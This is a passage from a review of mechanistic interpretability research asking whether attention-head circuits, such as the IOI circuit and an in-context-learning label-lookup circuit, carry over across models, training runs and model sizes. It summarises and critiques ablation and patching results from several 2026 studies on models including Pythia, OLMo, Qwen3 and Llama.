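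These results are evidence that the method can locate important heads in models hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. But a ranking like that of Pinier and colleagues doesn't show how the heads work together, or whether they are enough for the task. For example, *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) found four heads in Gemma 4 31B that ranked highly both for attending to matching words in English and for how much removing them hurt performance on tasks such as copying bit strings. Those four heads alone were not enough for any of the tasks.

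### An explanation that depended on the labels

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to explain what the correct-letter heads respond to. They reduced each head's queries and keys to three dimensions, which worked as well as the full versions on ordinary questions. The keys for A, B, C and D then formed four separate clusters, and the query pointed towards the cluster for the right answer. They guessed that the dimensions encoded an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts.

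| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| New separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A–D | The simplified heads recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| 1–4 instead of A–D | The model did the task poorly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The dimensions seem to encode a mixture of an item's place in the list and the identities of A to D, because switching to random letters had an effect but the dimensions still partly worked. The result with numbers is harder to interpret because the model performed poorly on them. In an informal check, the heads put almost no attention on the numbers, although they could still extract the information there.

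Nanda guessed that such features are about equally messy in small and large models. If so, small models are a reasonable place to study this messiness, but explanations won't be cleaner in larger ones.

### The same tasks in three models of similar size

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether models with similar abilities depend on similar heads. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, and the tasks were IOI, greater-than, continuing sequences such as days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu chose heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. For IOI, the changes in percentage points were:

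| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the recipient, like name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the giver, like S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. Xu found similar variety on the other tasks, with no two of the 12 combinations of task and model sharing both the same most important type and the same size of effect. Xu concludes that it makes no sense to ask for "the circuit" for a capability across models of this size.

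That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison requires effects to be the same size in both models, which rarely happens by chance. On the city task, removing previous-token heads did the most damage in both OLMo and OLMoE, lowering accuracy by 32 and 38 points respectively, and most people would count that as agreement.

The damage from removing a head also doesn't reveal its role. Xu's test would probably have given little importance to GPT-2 small's name movers, which write the answer, because backup heads take over when they are removed. Two models could therefore follow the same steps and differ only in which steps have backups.

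Other measurements by Xu suggest that more of the circuit carries over than the table indicates. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the giver hardly changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, removing both the heads that attend to the giver and those that attend to the recipient lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model then favoured the wrong name. Heads with the attention patterns of the IOI circuit's later stages therefore influence the choice of name in all three models.

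Xu's study doesn't allow a direct comparison between these models and GPT-2 small, because Xu excluded GPT-2 small after it ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues had measured 99.3%. A gap that large suggests that Xu's setup for that model differed from theirs or was faulty.

Xu's results give strong reason not to identify a circuit in a new model by attention pattern alone. On the city task, removing the five Pythia heads that best fitted the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, and their attention to the cities was a side effect. Excluding heads of this kind from the selection produced a set that helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it excluded the heads that the model used for the task.

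### The same recipe trained again

Even models with the same design and training data develop different heads from run to run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models from different random starting weights. They trained each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times, and each 12-layer design based on GPT-2 small 5 times. They then matched every head in one model to the head in the same layer of another run that had the most similar attention patterns. On the resulting similarity score, 1 means that every run has a head with identical patterns.

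In one 8-layer design, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. In GPT-2 small, that range includes the induction and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly, so the unstable heads had not simply moved to another layer.

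Training choices also affect stability. Switching to AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the model's weights, made heads in the deeper models more repeatable and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

These scores compare where heads attend, not what they write or which tasks they are used for. If one head performs a function in one training run and two heads share it in another, the score falls even though the algorithm may be the same. Showing that an algorithm has carried over requires an experiment on each of its steps.

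### One algorithm in three models

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran such experiments on Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt lists sentences followed by invented labels, for example "bar" after every complaint and "foo" after every compliment. It ends with an unlabelled sentence, and the model has to supply the label. In Qwen3-4B, the proposed circuit has these main parts:

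| Heads | Act at | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 16 duplicate-token heads | Each label | Signal that the label has appeared before |
| About 20 writers | Each label | Record the class of the sentence before the label |
| 2 query heads | Last position | Write the class of the new sentence |
| About 90 readers | Last position | Attend to labels with a matching class and copy them |
| 24 brakes | Last position | Lower the score of the most recent label |
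| Copiers in the last six layers | Last position | Turn what the readers collected into logits |

The reader heads resemble induction heads, but they match the class of a sentence instead of a particular token. Another signal controls whether they copy a label. If no label has appeared twice, they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy none.

Two experiments separated the kinds of information stored at a label. The researchers measured the margin in nats, which for one-token labels is the logit difference between the right label and the other one. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt lowered Qwen3-4B's margin by 7.18 nats, and patching only the value vectors at the labels in layers 21–29 reproduced 86% of that change. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching only the key vectors at the same positions and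 layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. The heads that read from the labels therefore use the stored class to determine where to attend and the label's identity to determine what to copy.

Gao and Gao then tested the connections in all three models. They took the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer and inserted them into the original run. The percentages below show how much of the full difference between the two prompts this reproduced.

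| Property or test | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader layers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Twenty readers patched | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| The same, with inputs to the late layers held fixed | 22% | 39% | 57% |
| Heads that write the new sentence's class | Mostly two | Many | Many |

In Qwen and SmolLM3, much of the readers' effect passes through later layers, while in Llama it reaches the logits directly. When no label repeated, Llama still gave a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. Qwen is the only model in which Gao and Gao could confirm that the repeat detectors affect the final answer.

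The researchers count a step as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction and a matched control does not, even if the strength of the effect differs by a factor of three. This standard is reasonable for judging whether models share an algorithm, but loose for judging whether they share a circuit. The central steps, storing a class with each label and looking it up later, replicate in all three models, though the routing around them varies.

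### Many heads with small effects

Removing any single reader head from Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Removing the 24 brake heads raised the margin by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it. In Llama, removing any single brake head changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, but removing 24 together raised it by 1.90 nats. Such groups are easy to miss in a search that removes one head at a time.

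Gao and Gao explain the large groups by the limited output of each head. In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer. A margin of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{1.3}{0.2} \right\rceil = 7$$

heads. In practice the work is spread more widely. When the right answer changed, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the margin and 46 for 80%.

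One of their own experiments shows that limited output can't be the whole explanation. Removing 17 of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on one set of labels. Amplifying the other three by a factor of four still left the margin 0.46 nats below normal, and a factor of eight made it worse. If the readers differed only in strength, amplifying the three should have made up for losing the rest, so the 17 must carry information that the three lack.

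The final version of the circuit has 189 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads, or 16%. This is close to the proportion in GPT-2 small, where the IOI circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of the total. But 189 heads are too many for a person to check one by one, so Gao and Gao describe groups of heads instead, and test each group against random heads from the same layers.

Testing the circuit as a whole gave a less convincing result. The researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads at the last position with activations from other prompts. An earlier version of the circuit with 79 heads kept 49% of the margin on one set of labels and 59% on another. The version with 189 heads produced margins more than twice the intact model's. Margins this large mean that the circuit omits much of what normally reduces the margin, although Gao and Gao call it complete in the layers where the lookup happens. The test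 also left every other position intact, so it doesn't show how the model stores the labels.

They also report that the circuit isn't minimal, because no single reader or brake head is necessary. This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues' original, which counts a head even if it matters only after other heads are removed. Nobody has run the original test on this circuit.

### New labels and longer prompts

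The reader group changes with the label. When the labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", the prompt's examples and the words' meanings both affected the answer. Gao and Gao separated the two by also running each prompt with its labels exchanged. If $M_{\text{normal}}$ and $M_{\text{exchanged}}$ are the two margins, then

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{normal}} - M_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}.$$

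$R$ is the part that follows the examples, and $P$ is the part that follows the meanings of the words. On the new prompts, the circuits found with invented labels kept only 24% of $R$ in Qwen, 44% in SmolLM3 and 47% in Llama. A search on these prompts added 110 heads in Qwen, many of them readers and brakes that had barely mattered with invented labels. With these heads added, the circuit kept $R$ close to its normal value.

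The same kinds of heads work with both types of label, but a list of heads found using one type omits many of those used for the other. A finding from one prompt template can therefore describe the algorithm correctly for other prompts but miss many of the heads that carry it out.

Longer prompts caused a different problem. If $n$ of the $N$ labels in a prompt match the new sentence's class, and $L$ is how much higher a reader scores matching labels than others, then the reader's total attention to matching labels should be

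$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + c},$$

where $c$ stands for the pull of everything else in the prompt. With $L$ and $c$ fitted to each head on prompts with twelve examples, the formula predicted attention fairly well when each class had only one example. In Qwen, the median error was 0.07. With eighteen examples, the error rose to 0.15, and the formula overestimated attention for more than 90% of heads. One reader gave matching labels a total of 0.18 of its attention when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. Readers seem to divide a fixed share of attention among the matching labels, which the shorter prompts had not revealed.

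### Model size and further training

Gao and Gao repeated the search in four sizes of Qwen3, removing one head at a time from the later layers.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Largest reader, as a share of the margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| $R$ (examples), in nats | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
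| $P$ (word meanings), in nats | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

All four models had readers and a working signal for repeated labels. The evidence for brakes is weaker in the two smallest models, because the statistical cutoff would pick out about 7 of 288 heads by chance. As size increases, $R$ outgrows $P$, so larger models are better at following examples that contradict the meanings of the words. Gao and Gao attribute this to a change in the balance between parts all four models share.

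The 4B and 8B models also share their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes, with the same head numbers. Numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so the task can't explain this match. The more likely cause is how the developer initialised or trained both models.

Heads also largely kept their roles when training continued from the same weights. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the 189 heads identified in the base model still accounted for 79% of $R$ on word labels. Both $R$ and $P$ were about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, so this training mostly changed the strength of existing parts. Roles can be less settled earlier in training, as in Pythia-1B, where the agreement circuit moved.

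Training data can also determine whether a part of the circuit develops. Gao and Gao trained four-layer models from scratch on a synthetic version of the task. When looking up a label was always rewarded, all six models learned the lookup but none developed the signal for repeated labels. When a lookup was rewarded only if some label had repeated, the signal appeared in all four models that learned this version. Those models needed only one or two readers, so large groups of readers aren't essential to the algorithm either.

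### Heads or directions

If ninety heads perform the same function, describing the information they exchange may be easier than describing the heads themselves. That information often lies along a few directions in the residual stream, as features do. In Qwen3-4B, the writer heads encode a sentence's class along one direction for each task, and another direction indicates that a label has repeated. Adding the repeat direction to a prompt without repeats makes the reader heads attend more to the labels, while adding a random direction of the same length has little effect.

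Directions may also be more consistent across training runs. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more similar between runs than the attention heads that write to it. However, the two scores aren't directly comparable because they came from different measures, and the one used for the stream ignores rotations. Two models can also represent the same information along different directions. Gao and Gao had to fit the repeat direction separately for each size of Qwen3, although the base model's direction still gave the right sign in the instruction-tuned version.

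Descriptions based on directions rather than heads can still fail to generalise. The three dimensions in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, for example, worked only partly on random letters. Directions can also leave much of the mechanism unexplained. Removing the repeat direction from the inputs to twenty readers' queries undid only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer. Gao and Gao looked for the rest of the effect in other heads and in the MLP layers but could not trace it to a second route.
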